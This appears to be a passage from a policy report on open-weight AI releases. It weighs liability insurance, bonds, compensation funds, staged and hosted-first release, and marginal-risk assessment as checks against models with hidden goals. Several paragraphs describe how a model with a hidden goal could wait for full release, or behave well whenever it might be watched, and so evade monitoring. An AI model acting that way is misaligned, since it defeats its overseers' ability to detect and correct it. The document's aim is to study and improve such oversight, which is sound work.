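Compulsory insurance could make more money available, and insurers might demand better tests or charge less for safer models. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and nobody has a record of claims for harm caused by a model's hidden goals. Many losses could also occur at once, because every copy of a model has the same defect. An insurer can cover thousands of house fires in different towns much more easily than one fault that affects thousands of businesses. The European Parliament and Council asked the Commission to report on whether insurance is available, but did not require it.

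A bond would avoid the need to predict claims. The developer would deposit money before publishing the weights and get it back after several years without proven harm. At a 5% annual cost of capital, a $100 million bond held for five years would cost the developer about $25 million. A large company could afford that, but a university or a small company probably could not. The developer would also have a reason to keep quiet about problems until it got the money back, so the bond would need to come with a duty to report them.

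A shared fund would be easier on small developers. In the United States, a tax on each vaccine dose pays for a federal fund that compensates people injured by vaccines. European countries can set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to sue, preferably funded without public money. Free models have no sale price to tax, so contributions might have to come from companies that sell hosted access or computing power. A fund would help the injured, but it would give each developer only a weak reason to be careful, because all contributors would share the cost of one developer's mistake.

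### Releasing in stages

A developer can let a few people use a model first, then more, and publish the weights last, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. A law such as the proposed MONITOR Act could make this kind of staged release a condition of approval.

Each release stage would reveal failures that are common among its users, including triggered failures that the developer did not think to test. It would miss triggers that occur only among people outside the group. Vetted security experts, for example, would not use a model as lonely teenagers do. The number of users should also grow gradually from one stage to the next. With no other evidence, a period without failures gives only an even chance that the next equally long period will also have none, so a month without failures among a hundred testers is weak evidence that a year with a million users will be free of them.

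The order of the stages matters because some of them cannot be undone, even before public release. If a developer lets 50 organisations download the weights, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Trusted users should therefore run the model on the developer's machines for as long as possible.

Casper and colleagues describe technical ways to share part of a model. In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on a server. Attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and researchers do not yet know how hard that would be for a large model. Another method encrypts the model so that people can't use it without the developer's help, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger than that.

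Releasing a model in stages would reveal a hidden goal if the model acted on it in ordinary use and somebody noticed. A model that waited for full release before acting on the goal would go undetected. A staged withdrawal of the polio vaccine would not have had this problem, because a virus cannot choose to wait.

### Months of closed operation before publication

A developer could also offer the model to the public as a hosted service for several months before publishing the same weights. This would produce far more evidence than any test. At 10 million conversations a day, the service would handle about 1.8 billion in six months. If monitors could recognise every failure and saw none, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 600 million by the rule of three. If they could recognise only one failure in a hundred, the limit would still be only about 1 in 6 million.

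Such a period should reveal most random failures and many triggered ones. It would probably have caught a problem like GPT-4o's flattery, which outsiders found soon after the update. It would miss delayed failures that take longer than the waiting period to appear. It would also miss faults that arise only when people retrain the model, since users of a hosted service usually can't change its weights freely. Testers would have to look for retraining faults separately, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

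The evidence applies only to the model that people used. A developer who retrained it just before publishing the weights would need new tests. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any important change.

How much monitored hosted use reduces the risk of hidden goals depends on how likely monitoring is to expose one. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of having a hidden goal. If six months of monitoring would expose 60% of hidden goals and finds none, the chance falls to about 0.4%. To reach the 0.1% in the earlier example, monitoring would have to expose about 90%. Because hosted use is real use, it could expose a model that behaves well only in recognisable tests. But if a model with a hidden goal would behave well whenever somebody might be watching, it would pass, and the chance of a hidden goal would remain close to 1%.

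While a model's weights are held back, people who need to run it on private data or adapt it to a neglected language cannot do so. If a model's use now peaks about 18 months after release, as it did for 2023 models in Trišović's papers, a six-month delay is a third of that time. The delay may not be justified for a model well behind others already available for download.

### Counting only the added risk

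Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, which Zhang defines as the increase in risk beyond what is already within reach. OpenAI did so when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing and monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those far behind.

This approach can reveal that a model offers new help with hacking or biological weapons. It would miss a danger that existing models share, because the comparison would show no increase. Zhang adds that people need to agree on a baseline, which is often difficult. The baseline also tends to rise, as it did during the gpt-oss tests. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, so the least careful developer can set the standard.

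Marginal risk works especially badly for hidden goals. If ten models are already public and each has an independent 1% chance of having a hidden goal, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. An eleventh such model raises that by 0.9 percentage points, to about 10.5%. The ten earlier releases therefore barely reduce the risk the new model adds, even if all eleven score the same on every ability test.

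A new model can lower the total risk if it replaces a more dangerous one, as the newer polio vaccine did when it replaced a more dangerous strain. A developer could make that argument if it had good evidence that its model was safer and that users of the older model would switch.
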